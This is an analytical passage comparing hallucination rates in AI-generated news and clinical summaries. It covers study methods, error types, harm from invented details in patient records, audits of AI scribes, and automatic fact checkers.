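Deleting the unsupported detail avoids the problem but loses some information. The summary of Kohl's death would have been faithful without an age. But a method designed to preserve the sentence's level of detail can go wrong even when it has medical notes to draw on. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the original reference said that a patient had received two cough medicines, which the matching notes did not mention. The revised version dropped them and said that she was on BiPAP, a breathing-support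 machine, when she arrived on the ward.

Adams and colleagues present this revision as supported. But according to the notes, emergency staff had taken her off the machine before the transfer, and she spent the night on ordinary oxygen. The doctor who mentioned the cough medicines was probably right, so the revision seems to have replaced a true statement with a false one.

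## Do medical summaries contain more errors than news summaries?

The evidence does not settle this. Two studies had people check summaries of both news stories and medical research articles and reached opposite results. Neither study included patient records. Comparing error rates from separate studies doesn't help much, because researchers count errors in different units and disagree about what an error is.

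One of the two direct comparisons found an error rate about three times as high in news summaries as in medical ones. There are still reasons to expect medicine to be harder. *Beyond Literal Summarization* notes that hallucinations tend to become more common when a task involves long texts or specialist knowledge, and summarizing clinical notes involves both.

### News, medical research and bills

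In *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains*, Ramprasad and colleagues used 50 news articles from the XSum and CNN/DailyMail datasets, 50 research articles from PubMed (a database of medical literature) and 50 US bills. GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL, an open model from Google, each summarised every text using the same one-line instruction, which produced 100 summaries for each type of text.

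The researchers hired two linguists for news, two lawyers for bills and two doctors for PubMed. In the first round, these experts marked every sentence that was inconsistent with the source. In the second, they sorted the errors by origin and searched the internet to classify the extrinsic ones as true, outdated or unconfirmed.

| | News | Bills | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences per source | 26.4 | 78.4 | 80.0 |
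| Sentences per summary | 3.43 | 3.59 | 4.01 |
| Faulty sentences per summary | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Faulty share of sentences | 12.8% | 10.6% | 4.0% |
| Sentences on which the experts agreed | 91% | 79% | 93% |
| Kappa | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

The faulty share is the third row divided by the second. Flan-T5 made more errors than GPT-3.5 overall, but both models made the most errors on news.

News summaries also had more extrinsic errors, while errors in the specialised texts usually came from misreading the source. This difference in the mix of errors doesn't mean that intrinsic errors were more frequent in medical summaries. Even if every PubMed error had been intrinsic, only 4.0 per cent of sentences would have had one. News summaries would have exceeded that rate if a third of their errors were intrinsic.

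The labels for news are also uncertain. In one summary, a book by "Jeffrey Silberman" had won a prize for the best book "in the English language". One annotator objected to "in the English language" and labeled the error "intrinsic". The other pointed out that the article did not give Silberman's first name and labeled the error "extrinsic". Both details came from outside the article, so both errors were extrinsic under the study's definition, but the study counts the sentence as "mixed".

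### How often the doctors agreed

The doctors gave the same verdict on 93 per cent of sentences, but they rarely marked the same sentence as faulty. If each doctor marked a share $q$ of the sentences, the agreement expected by chance is:

$$p_e = 1 - 2q(1-q)$$

With 93 per cent agreement and a kappa of 0.11, $q$ is about 0.04, which means each doctor marked about 16 of the 401 sentences. They disagreed on 7 per cent of the sentences, or 28. Since they made roughly 32 marks in total, both doctors marked the same sentence only two or three times.

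The low error rate for PubMed holds despite this problem. The linguists marked many of the same sentences, so counting only errors that both experts found would widen the gap between news and medicine. The finding about error types is much weaker, because it depends on a handful of medical sentences, most of which only one doctor marked.

The choice of articles may also have favoured the medical summaries. To fit the models' limits, Ramprasad and colleagues kept only articles shorter than 4,096 tokens. This left about 22,000 news articles but only about 200 from PubMed, so the medical sample was made up of unusually short papers.

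### Did the models copy more from medical articles?

Ramprasad and colleagues suggest that the PubMed summaries had fewer errors because the models copied more from the source texts. They measured copying as the share of three-word sequences in a summary that also occur in its source. This share was highest for PubMed, especially in Flan-T5's summaries.

They also measured the correlation between copying and accuracy within each field. It was 0.61 for news, 0.38 for bills and 0.16 for PubMed. Copying was therefore associated with accuracy in news, as in the older news research, but only very weakly in PubMed, where it was supposed to explain the low error rate.

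The weak correlation does not rule out the explanation. Most PubMed summaries had no marked errors, so there was little variation in accuracy that copying could explain. A better test would be to have a model summarise the same medical articles twice, once copying closely and once using new words.

### Did the models know too much about the news?

The other suggestion is that the models were trained on more news and added information from that training to their summaries. To measure this, the researchers gave each model only a title and asked it to write an overview of the topic. They compared the overview with the original article using ROUGE-L recall, which divides the length of the longest word sequence the two texts share by the length of the original article.

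Recall was higher for news, but this measure favours short articles. A 300-word overview can match at most 75 per cent of a 400-word news story and at most 15 per cent of a 2,000-word research paper, however much the model has learned about either subject. The PubMed articles had three times as many sentences as the news articles, so length alone could have produced much of the difference in recall.

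A second check avoids the problem of length. The researchers searched C4, a large collection of web text used to train the T5 models, for key terms from each title and found more matching documents for news than for PubMed articles or bills. This is better evidence of exposure, but it shows only that the web contains more pages about those news topics, not that a model took any particular error from them.

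Research on a different task suggests the opposite. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested how often language models invent academic references. The rate was 26.6 per cent in language processing and AI, 39.4 per cent in biomedical research and 50.1 per cent in structural engineering. The paper attributes this order to how much of each field's literature was in the models' training data, with more literature leading to fewer invented references.

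Both results can be right. A model that has to recall a reference needs knowledge from training, whereas a summariser is given the article. Knowledge from outside the article can then end up in the summary, just as models overrode documents that conflicted with what they had learned. Niu and colleagues found a lower error rate on recent news, but this supports the idea only slightly because those articles were also shorter.

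Ramprasad and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. They tested two models that are now old, used a single prompt, and compared only three fields. News differs from medical research in length, vocabulary and structure as well as in familiarity, and three fields are too few to separate the effects of these differences.

### A later study with the opposite result

*Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared summaries of six kinds of text, with 25 documents of each kind. The table shows the share of summary sentences with an error. The proprietary models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The open ones were Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

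| Source | Average length | Errors, proprietary models | Errors, open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookings | 243 words | 4.4% | 8.5% |
| News (CNN and Daily Mail) | 504 words | 10.6% | 7.4% |
| Meetings | 547 words | 21.6% | 25.2% |
| Interviews | 1,109 words | 10.3% | 11.9% |
| Medical research (PubMed) | 2,360 words | 16.4% | 19.4% |
| Government reports | 3,401 words | 13.2% | 10.6% |

Medical summaries had more errors than news summaries for both groups of models. When the researchers translated the same documents into Chinese and had the models summarise them in Chinese, the medical summaries again had more errors, though the gap was smaller.

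The length of the medical articles does not fully explain this. Government reports were even longer, but their summaries had fewer errors. Summaries of meetings had the most errors, although the meetings were about as short as news stories. Meetings have several speakers, so a summariser can attribute a statement to the wrong person, as happens with consultations.

The news rates in the two studies are similar, at 12.8 per cent for Ramprasad and colleagues and 7 to 11 per cent here. The medical rates differ much more, at 4.0 per cent and 16 to 19 per cent respectively, so they are the main disagreement to explain.

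The annotators may be part of the reason. Min and colleagues used crowd workers instead of doctors and gave them arguments written by three AI agents, all running on Llama 3.1. An "advocate" defended each summary sentence, a "skeptic" attacked it and an "adjudicator" suggested a verdict. The skeptic was instructed to cite at least one source sentence that cast doubt on the summary. A reader without medical training might find a weak objection about a drug trial harder to dismiss than one about a football match.

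The workers agreed less often on medicine, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46 compared with 0.67 for news. Two language-processing specialists later rechecked 624 sentences from across the dataset and found the labels 92.8 per cent accurate, giving equal weight to sentences with and without errors. Like the workers, they were not medical specialists. But Ramprasad's doctors agreed so rarely that they may have missed many errors. Having doctors relabel the 25 medical articles in the later study would be a cheap way to find out which explanation is right.

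*UniSumEval*, an earlier dataset from the same group, also includes news and PubMed texts, but it cannot show which field's summaries contain more errors. From 200 documents in each field, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024) deliberately kept 25 for which an automatic checker had found an error in a summary by at least one of nine models. If such documents were rare in one field and common in the other, this selection would hide the difference.

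### Results from newer models

No comparison from 2026 resolves the conflict. *CHI* (2026) tests an automatic index of hallucination on 200 XSum articles and 200 PubMed articles. Its researchers chose news and medicine because they expected wrong names in news and wrong relations between things in medical abstracts. This expectation fits Ramprasad and colleagues' finding that models mostly misread medical articles, but it is the researchers' reason for choosing the fields, not a test result.

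Newer models may add more unsupported claims to summaries of medical research than the older study suggests. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 200 clinical trials for patients, healthcare providers and payers. Unsupported claims were the main problem for all three models. The difference from Ramprasad's results could come from the task, since a model explaining a trial to a patient is likely to add background information that a plain summary does not need.

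### Converting sentence rates to note rates

Most published rates come from studies of one field, so comparing them requires at least a common unit. The consultation notes studied by Asgari and colleagues had hallucinations in 1.47 per cent of sentences, which sounds very low. But the 450 notes contained 12,999 sentences, or about 29 each. If errors occur independently, the chance that a note contains at least one is:

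$$1 - (1 - 0.0147)^{28.9} \approx 0.35$$

About 35 per cent of notes would therefore have contained a hallucination. The true share depends on how the errors were distributed, and could be at most 42 per cent, if each of the 191 faulty sentences was in a different note.

The design of the experiments lowers this limit. One procedure produced 54 of the faulty sentences in only 25 notes. The other 137 could have affected at most 137 notes, so the maximum is:

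$$\frac{25 + 137}{450} = 36\%$$

If several errors often occurred in the same note, the share would be lower still. The sentence rate alone cannot show by how much.

Changing the unit can reverse a comparison. The last column below makes the same assumption of independent errors.

| Summaries | Sentences each | Faulty sentences | Summaries with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, Ramprasad and colleagues | 3.4 | 12.8% | 38% |
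| PubMed, Ramprasad and colleagues | 4.0 | 4.0% | 15% |
| Consultation notes, Asgari and colleagues | 28.9 | 1.47% | 35% |

The consultation notes had a much smaller share of sentences with errors than the PubMed summaries, but more than twice the estimated share of documents with errors. The sentence rate is useful to a reader judging whether a single sentence is reliable, but a doctor who has to sign the whole note needs the document rate.

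In Niu and colleagues' dataset, 7.8 per cent of GPT-4's news summaries contained an error. The summaries in that dataset averaged 124 words, or perhaps five or six sentences. By the same calculation as before, 7 to 9 per cent of texts that short would contain an error at the consultation notes' rate of 1.47 per cent per sentence. The two studies defined errors differently, so the match may be a coincidence, but the notes' greater length alone could make them look several times worse than news summaries.

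Each XSum summary is a single sentence, so its error rates per sentence and per summary are the same. Older systems had error rates of 73 to 79 per cent on XSum, far above GPT-4's 1.47 per cent of sentences, but those older systems were small networks from 2020.

### Where the range of 1.47 to 61.6 per cent comes from

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026), a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, reports hallucination rates from 1.47 to 61.6 per cent. It cites a review for this range, *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues, 2025).

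The text of the review does not give the range. The lower figure is evidently the sentence rate from Asgari and colleagues, whose preprint appeared in September 2024, after the review's literature search ended in June. The review cites the preprint only for its method of assessing risk. Khoruzhaya and colleagues name no other source for the 61.6 per cent, so it is unclear what the figure counts or which model produced it.

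The range still fairly reflects how widely results differ. The table lists some published medical rates, including one from *CuraView* (2026), a system that checks discharge summaries against patient records.

| Study | Summaries | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Consultation notes, mostly by GPT-4 | Sentences | 1.47% |
| *CuraView* | Discharge summaries by Meditron-7B | Sentences | 29.2% |
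| Taylor and colleagues | Drafts by a commercial scribe | Notes with a hallucination | 11.5% |
| Eminovic and colleagues | Stroke reports, small fine-tuned models | Summaries with a hallucination | 23–25% |
| Williams and colleagues | Emergency visits, GPT-4 | Summaries with a hallucination | 42% |
| Williams and colleagues | Emergency visits, GPT-3.5 | Summaries with a hallucination | 64% |
| Hegselmann and colleagues | Patient instructions, Llama 2 | Errors per summary | 2.60 |

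The rate for GPT-3.5 is above the supposed maximum of 61.6 per cent. Eminovic and colleagues note that their rates lie within the range reported for medical summaries, but that range is so broad that almost any rate would fall within it.

Results also look different when reported as an average number of errors per summary. Hegselmann and colleagues cut Llama 2's average by 40 per cent, from 2.60 to 1.55, by cleaning its training examples. If the errors were distributed randomly among the summaries, the share of summaries with at least one error would have fallen only from about 93 to 79 per cent.

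### Definitions, tasks and models

The same summaries can have different error rates under different definitions, as with Augnito's strict and lenient judges. *MedHal* (2025) describes a dataset that labels "hallucination", "inference" and "misunderstanding" separately in summaries of consultations. Counting only "hallucination" would leave out some statements that Asgari and colleagues would have included.

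The error rate also depends on whether a study counts only the sentences that every annotator marked as errors or all those that at least one annotator marked. In the hospital summaries that Bedi and colleagues tested, both clinicians marked 1.8 per cent of sentences as unsupported, while at least one clinician marked 6.1 per cent.

Studies also give models different tasks. In *FActBench* (2025), medical experts gave summaries a factual score of 84.0 out of 100, summaries for lay readers 88.7, and texts that models wrote without a source 62.7. A review that combines these tasks would make medical summarisation look less reliable than it is.

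*CuraView* and Asgari and colleagues both counted sentences, but their rates differ by a factor of 20. Meditron-7B is a much smaller model than GPT-4, and hospital records are longer and more complicated than acted consultations. Asgari and colleagues also used doctors to check for errors, whereas *CuraView* used another language model and describes its 29.2 per cent as a screening estimate. Its detector classed 38 of the 45 flagged sentences as invented facts, so most were probably extrinsic errors.

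The choice of model can affect error rates as much as the field does. HALOGEN reports rates of 2 to 70 per cent for different models summarising the same news articles, a range at least as wide as the one reported for medicine.

A model can also lower its error rate by leaving out information. *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information* tested summaries of intensive-care records from Ireland. GPT-4 produced all four hallucinations, including a blood transfusion for low platelets. ChatGPT and Llama 2 produced none, but their summaries included fewer facts, and the evaluators complained of missing clinical events and treatments.

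Few studies provide enough detail to adjust for all this. Only four of the 30 studies that Bednarczyk and colleagues reviewed both classified and counted errors. Of the 20 that used human evaluators, only four reported how well the evaluators agreed, and half evaluated 50 documents or fewer. The new checklist requires researchers to explain how they detect hallucinations, but that requirement does not specify whether to count sentences, facts or whole summaries.

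## When is an unsupported statement harmless, and when is it dangerous?

A hallucination rate counts a politician's correct first name and an invented drug allergy equally if the source mentions neither. The name may help a reader, while the allergy could lead a doctor to withhold the best antibiotic. The risk depends partly on whether the addition is true and partly on whether anyone can find out before acting on it.

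### True additions in news

Maynez and colleagues accept additions that are true and helpful, such as the year of the London mayoral election, because people naturally use background knowledge when they paraphrase a text. A good sports report, for example, draws on knowledge of the game, and a summary for a particular audience should draw on knowledge of that audience.

This policy would help little if nearly all additions were false, as they were in the summaries by their own four systems. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found a larger share of true additions in summaries by BART. Two of the researchers and three graduate students labelled 2,838 names, dates, numbers and other entities in 800 summaries of BBC articles. If the article did not support an entity, they looked for evidence online.

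| Entity | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| Extrinsic and true | 441 | 15.5% |
| Extrinsic, and false or impossible to confirm | 421 | 14.8% |
| Intrinsic | 55 | 1.9% |

Of the 862 extrinsic entities, 51 per cent were true. For example, one article referred only to "Mr Juncker", and BART correctly expanded this to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", which helps readers who don't follow European politics.

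This looks far better than the result for BERTS2S, partly because Cao and colleagues judged each entity separately instead of rejecting a whole summary for one false detail. They also left out invented events and causes, which are not entities. But they counted an entity as false if they found nothing online to confirm or refute it, so some of the 421 may have been true.

A reader who sees only the summary still can't tell the true half from the false half. Cao and colleagues tried to separate them using two probabilities from language models:

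$$p_{\text{prior}} = P(e \mid c) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{posterior}} = P(e \mid c, S)$$

Here $e$ is the entity, $c$ is the rest of the summary and $S$ is the article. If adding the article makes "Jean-Claude" much more probable, the article probably contains some evidence for the name. A classifier that used the entity's probabilities with and without the article, and whether the entity occurred in the article, correctly classified 91 per cent of entities as true or false. Checking only whether the words occurred in the article was correct for 81 per cent.

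### Who can check a statement about a patient?

This method works for Mr Juncker because thousands of web pages describe him, but public sources rarely describe an individual patient. Patients report penicillin allergy more often than any other drug allergy, so "allergic to penicillin" would look plausible in almost anyone's notes. That isn't evidence that this patient has the allergy.

A clinician can check an unsupported statement only against the record, the patient or their own memory, and each has gaps. Patients know whether they take a drug and whether the clinician listened to their chest, but few know their potassium level. The clinician remembers the examination, at least for a few days. The record holds the test results but may be incomplete, so a patient may have an allergy that it does not mention.

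These gaps make extrinsic errors harder to rule out than intrinsic ones. A checker can expose an intrinsic error by finding one line that conflicts with it. No line conflicts with an extrinsic error, so the checker has to search the whole record and may still need to ask the patient.

Even a true addition is less useful in a patient's record than in a news story, because clinicians need to know where a diagnosis came from. If software adds "diabetes" and happens to be right, the next doctor may wrongly assume that someone has done a blood test.

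*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes mistakes collected by Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog. One scribe recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. Stanciuc considers patients least equipped to catch such mistakes. That seems too pessimistic here, since a patient who had never taken Prozac would notice immediately. Another scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one that had a similar name, and the same patient might well miss that mistake.

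### Similar errors, different consequences

The harm from an unsupported statement depends on what it leads someone to do. Extrinsic errors may be harder to check than intrinsic ones, but neither kind is always more dangerous.

**Reversed negations.** In one of the Healthwatch cases, a test result read "null demyelination", meaning no damage to the protective coating around the nerves. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient heard that they had this damage, which underlies multiple sclerosis. This intrinsic error must have been frightening, but a specialist who repeated the test would probably have discovered it. Wrongly adding a "no" could be worse, because a doctor who believes a result is normal has no reason to repeat the test.

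The most common error that models made in the German stroke reports was naming the wrong side of the body. This error may have no effect when a doctor is about to remove a clot, because the images show which artery is blocked. In a referral for kidney surgery, the same error could lead a surgeon to remove the healthy kidney if every later check failed.

Summaries sometimes record an abandoned plan as if it had been carried out. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, tested three commercial scribes and recorded 618 findings, some of which appear to duplicate others. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) recounts one from a staged consultation. The clinician suggested a rigid thumb splint, then chose a wrist brace instead, but the scribe recorded the splint as applied. Anyone who looked at the patient's wrist could correct this. The same mistake is more serious when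 a doctor considers a drug and the summary lists it as given, as happened in the calls about heart attacks, because nobody can see whether a patient has already had a dose.

The outpatient appointments that GPT-4 invented in emergency summaries did not change anyone's diagnosis. But a patient might wait for a call that never comes, and the family doctor might assume that a specialist has taken over.

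An invented normal finding, such as "lungs clear", is true of most patients, including many whom nobody examined. It is dangerous because it fills a gap that would otherwise prompt a question. A nurse will ask the patient about allergies if that field is blank, but may not if it says "none known".

### How an error spreads from note to note

Once a clinician signs a note, it becomes a source for later documents. An invented allergy could spread like this:

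1. A scribe adds "allergic to penicillin" to a draft, and a busy doctor signs it.
2. Months later, a hospital doctor copies the allergy into an admission record.
3. A summariser condenses that record into discharge instructions and includes the allergy.

The statement was an extrinsic error in the first document, but it is faithful in the third because that document's source supports it. Comparing the discharge instructions with the hospital record would not reveal the error. A later reader may take the three mentions as confirmation, although they all come from one mistake.

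Copying was common before language models arrived. EHRIntelligence quotes the epidemiologist Katherine Goodman, who described electronic records as full of "lengthy cut-and-pasted content". Suppose that each clinician who reuses a false statement has a 20 per cent chance of correcting it. The chance that it survives five of them is:

$$(1 - 0.2)^5 \approx 0.33$$

The chance that a mistake will be corrected is unknown, but it probably falls over time as the doctor who saw the patient forgets the visit. Healthwatch warned that mistakes may stay in the record unless the patient notices them.

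### Severity and likelihood

Most clinical safety assessments, like the risk estimates by Asgari and colleagues, combine the severity of a possible harm with its likelihood. In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) rated models' answers to medical questions using severity levels from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality: no harm, mild harm, moderate harm, severe or life-threatening injury, and death. Other researchers have adapted these levels for summaries.

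The likelihood of harm is much lower than the likelihood of an error. An error harms a patient only if nobody corrects it and it then affects the patient's care:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{error}) \times P(\text{uncorrected} \mid \text{error}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{uncorrected error})$$

The table compares two errors using invented numbers.

| | "Lungs clear", but nobody listened | Penicillin allergy becomes "no allergies" |
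|---|---|---|
| Notes with the error | 2% | 0.2% |
| Errors that nobody corrects | 90% | 50% |
| Uncorrected errors that harm the patient | 0.1% | 5% |
| Patients harmed per 100,000 notes | 1.8 | 5 |

In this example, the allergy error is one-tenth as common but harms nearly three times as many patients. It would also get a higher severity grade, because an allergic reaction can kill. Safety teams usually combine the two grades in a grid instead of multiplying them, because it isn't meaningful to call death five times as bad as mild harm.

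Most studies of summaries measure only the first row. Asgari and colleagues also separated major errors from minor ones, but they used acted consultations, with no later doctor to mislead, so they couldn't measure how often errors go uncorrected. Khoruzhaya and colleagues report that only one of the 30 studies reviewed by Bednarczyk and colleagues analysed risks to patient safety. *Safety principles for medical summarization using generative AI* (Obika, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) proposes starting from existing safety standards and adding new methods for the particular risks of language models.

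Severity grades are also less objective than they look. Singhal and colleagues point out that doctors often disagree about the severity of harm even in real incidents, where they know what happened. People who rate a machine-written text have to imagine the patient, the reader and the decision. Agreement was also poor among the clinicians who graded risk for Kim and colleagues' study of case reports.

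### Are experts' summaries safer?

An early comparison suggested that doctors' summaries could do more harm than a model's. *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (Van Veen et al., 2023) compared summaries by medical experts with summaries by GPT-4, which was given examples of good summaries in its prompt. Ten physicians judged the pairs without knowing who or what wrote each summary.

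The researchers then selected 27 pairs of radiology summaries and 44 pairs of progress-note summaries in which the physicians had found one summary clearly less complete or correct than the other. They asked how much harm using the worse summary could cause and how likely that harm was. The harm percentages below count pairs without a clear difference as harmless. The researchers also counted three kinds of false content.

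| | Medical experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of possible harm | 22% | 16% |
| Likelihood of possible harm | 14% | 12% |
| Misread something ambiguous | 9% | 6% |
| Changed a fact | 4% | 2% |
| Invented information | 12% | 5% |

Summaries by both the model and the experts contained more invented information, which roughly corresponds to extrinsic errors, than changed facts, which roughly correspond to intrinsic ones. Some of the experts' mistakes were serious. One expert confused left and right in a radiology summary, and another added a urinary tract infection that the note did not support. A physician who reviewed the second summary assumed that the model had invented the infection.

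The two figures for the extent of harm add up to 38 per cent, slightly more than the design should allow. The 71 pairs are 35.5 per cent of the 200 that physicians compared for these two tasks, and only one summary in each pair should count as the worse one. Some pairs may have counted against both writers, or the percentages may be based on a different total.

A more basic problem is that the physicians could judge the summaries only against the text they were given. Some of the expert summaries came from doctors who were caring for the patients, so a diagnosis that looked invented may have been real, and including it could have protected the patient. Bednarczyk and colleagues also argue that the study's design and methods do not justify the claim that models outperform experts.

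Doctors did better than the model in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, published in late 2024. Clinicians rated notes for handing over emergency patients from 1 to 5. For patient safety, the doctors' notes averaged 4.50 and the model's 4.06. For correctness, the averages were 4.90 and 4.52, and 8.7 per cent of the model's ratings were 3, compared with 1.3 per cent of the doctors'. The two studies' tasks differ too much to show whether models or doctors are safer in general, but the second is closer to a situation where another clinician has to act on the text.

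Deschepper (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, reports a more recent evaluation in which 31 Flemish clinicians, nearly all doctors, each assessed GPT-4o's summaries of 30 discharge letters. The letters were altered versions of real ones. Nearly 70 per cent of the overall ratings were "good" or "very good", but the medication section had the most hallucinations and the weakest agreement between clinicians. A favourable overall rating is therefore poor evidence of safety, because a single wrong drug can matter more than everything else in the summary.

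### False headlines on iPhones

News summaries can also do harm, though usually of a different kind. In December 2024, an Apple feature that condenses iPhone notifications produced a summary under the BBC's name that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, whom prosecutors had accused of murdering the US health insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. The BBC said the other two items in the notification, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate.

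A month earlier, a summary of *New York Times* alerts had apparently included "Netanyahu arrested". The story reported that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. Readers normally take such a warrant to mean the suspect is still free, so this was an intrinsic error in the contradiction-based sense. Straight Arrow News' *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines* lists other errors, including a false claim that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay and the naming of a darts champion hours before the competition began.

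The BBC complained in December 2024. In January, Apple promised to make it clearer that AI had written the summaries, but this promise drew further criticism. According to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, the company then switched the feature off for news and entertainment apps and put its summaries for other apps in italics. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, wanted it to stay off until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines, a standard that no current summariser could meet.

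The false headlines damaged the reputations of the people they named and of the news organisations whose logos appeared beside them. But the original stories were public, so readers and journalists could quickly show that the summaries were wrong. Far fewer people read a patient's record, and most of them have no reason to doubt a false line in it.

### Audits of AI scribes

Errors in patient notes rarely become public, so official audits are especially useful. An audit in Ontario covered 20 AI scribes that the province had approved for healthcare providers. Nine of them fabricated information or suggested treatments that nobody had discussed, according to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find* (2026).

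This does not mean that 45 per cent of the notes had such an error. Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that the tests used two simulated consultations. If every scribe wrote one note for each and all had the same error rate $p$, then:

$$1 - (1 - p)^2 = 0.45 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.26$$

About a quarter of the notes would then have contained invented information, but 40 notes from two conversations are too few for a reliable estimate.

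According to HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*, the responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, replied that the errors had occurred while the province was reviewing the products, not during appointments. An entry in the OECD's *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* (2026) also mentions "some actual use", but software generated that text, so it is weak evidence against his account. The tests still matter for patients because the province went on to approve these products.

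Crawford also stressed that doctors make the final decisions. But the auditor found no requirement for users to confirm that they had checked the notes (CP24, 2026). The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) recommends building this confirmation into the software. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, agreed to explore whether future contracts could require it. The agency refused to give more weight to accuracy, bias, security and privacy when choosing products, though it accepted minimum scores.

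Requiring doctors to confirm the note would make responsibility clearer, but it wouldn't prove that they had checked it. It would help most if doctors reviewed the note soon after the visit, while they still remembered what they had said and examined.

### Are scribes medical devices?

Regulators' powers over scribes depend largely on whether the software counts as a medical device. In England, 27 scribes were in use by August 2026. Stanciuc reports that the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which published guidance that month, had not classified them as devices. They therefore did not have to pass the safety and effectiveness tests required of devices before use.

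Goodman, an outside expert, predicted in early 2024 that tools for summarising patient data would probably fall outside the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of devices, and warned that this could put patients at risk. The prediction predates most of the scribes now in use.

*AI Scribes Facing Strict Medical Device Rules* (Yesil, 2026) reports that Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration assessed 12 scribes and found that eight had functions that met the definition of a medical device. None of the suppliers had registered their software as one, relying instead on standard disclaimers. A disclaimer advising doctors to check every note does not make an invented allergy easier to recognise.

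## Can automatic checkers find both kinds in clinical text?

Doctors could check notes more easily if software marked the sentences most likely to be wrong. Existing checkers catch many unsupported statements in clinical text but also raise many false alarms. It is much less clear how well they find each kind of error, because most clinical tests give contradictions and additions the same label.

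### Four ways to check one sentence

Suppose the findings are again "Small right pleural effusion, unchanged. New left basal opacity", and the summary is "New right pleural effusion due to heart failure". Whichever definition we use, "new" is an intrinsic error and "due to heart failure" is an extrinsic one.

An entailment model estimates whether the findings entail the sentence, contradict it or are neutral towards it. These three labels match the contradiction-based definition, but the model assigns only one label to this sentence, which needs two. Many checkers also reduce the output to a single consistency score, which doesn't show the kind of error.

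A question-answering checker turns parts of the summary into questions, answers them from the source and compares those answers with the summary. The findings don't answer "What caused the effusion?", so the checker should flag "heart failure". It will catch "new" only if it asks whether the effusion is new, but these systems mostly build questions around names and noun phrases.

A name check searches the source for the names, numbers or medical terms in the summary and flags any that are missing. It flags "heart failure" but accepts "new", "right" and "pleural effusion", which all occur in the findings. Like MedCAT, it misses any error made entirely of words from the source.

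The newest method uses a language model as a judge. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) compares judges that check the whole summary at once with judges that first split it into small facts. Splitting the example gives three claims: there is a right effusion, it is new, and heart failure caused it. A judge can reject the last two for different reasons, but it may instead accept the heart failure claim based on the general knowledge that heart failure often causes effusions.

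### How often is a missing name an error?

Akani, Favre and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing named entity hallucination risk to ensure faithful summary generation*, tested the assumption behind name checks on CNN and Daily Mail articles. Three annotators examined 290 names, dates and quantities in summaries by BART. Half matched the article's wording exactly, 86 were variants, such as a date in a different format, and 59 were absent from the article.

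The annotators could infer only 29 per cent of the absent items from the article, as a reader can infer the USA from New York. They classed the other 42 items (71 per cent) as hallucinations. A missing name is therefore a useful warning if the checker recognises variants. An exact search would have flagged 145 items, including the 86 variants, most of which the summaries used correctly. In clinical notes, medical paraphrases would add to these false alarms.

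About 10 per cent of the items that occurred in the article were used in the wrong context, producing roughly 23 errors that a name check cannot detect. Akani and colleagues deliberately chose a sample with many non-matching names, so these errors probably make up a larger share in ordinary summaries.

### Recall by kind of error in news

Tang and colleagues ran several checkers on their news summaries that each contained a single type of error. The table shows recall, the percentage of these faulty summaries that a checker flagged. It combines the results for noun phrase, predicate and whole-sentence errors, weighted by the number of summaries of each type. QuestEval and QAFactEval use question answering, the two SummaC checkers use entailment, and ChatGPT gave a yes-or-no verdict.

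| Checker | CNN and Daily Mail, intrinsic | CNN and Daily Mail, extrinsic | XSum, intrinsic | XSum, extrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | 60 | 71 | 39 | 50 |
| QAFactEval | 55 | 73 | 71 | 64 |
| SummaC-ZS | 67 | 78 | 54 | 45 |
| SummaC-Conv | 63 | 70 | 56 | 65 |
| ChatGPT | 53 | 59 | 85 | 81 |

All five checkers found extrinsic errors more often than intrinsic ones in the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, but three of the five found intrinsic errors more often on XSum. Therefore, neither kind is always easier to detect, and a checker's strengths on one news dataset may not carry over to another, let alone to medical text.

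Checkers based on question answering were also not consistently weaker on predicates, contrary to expectation. In XSum summaries, QAFactEval found 75 per cent of intrinsic predicate errors and 67 per cent of intrinsic noun phrase errors. In summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, it found 52 and 56 per cent, respectively.

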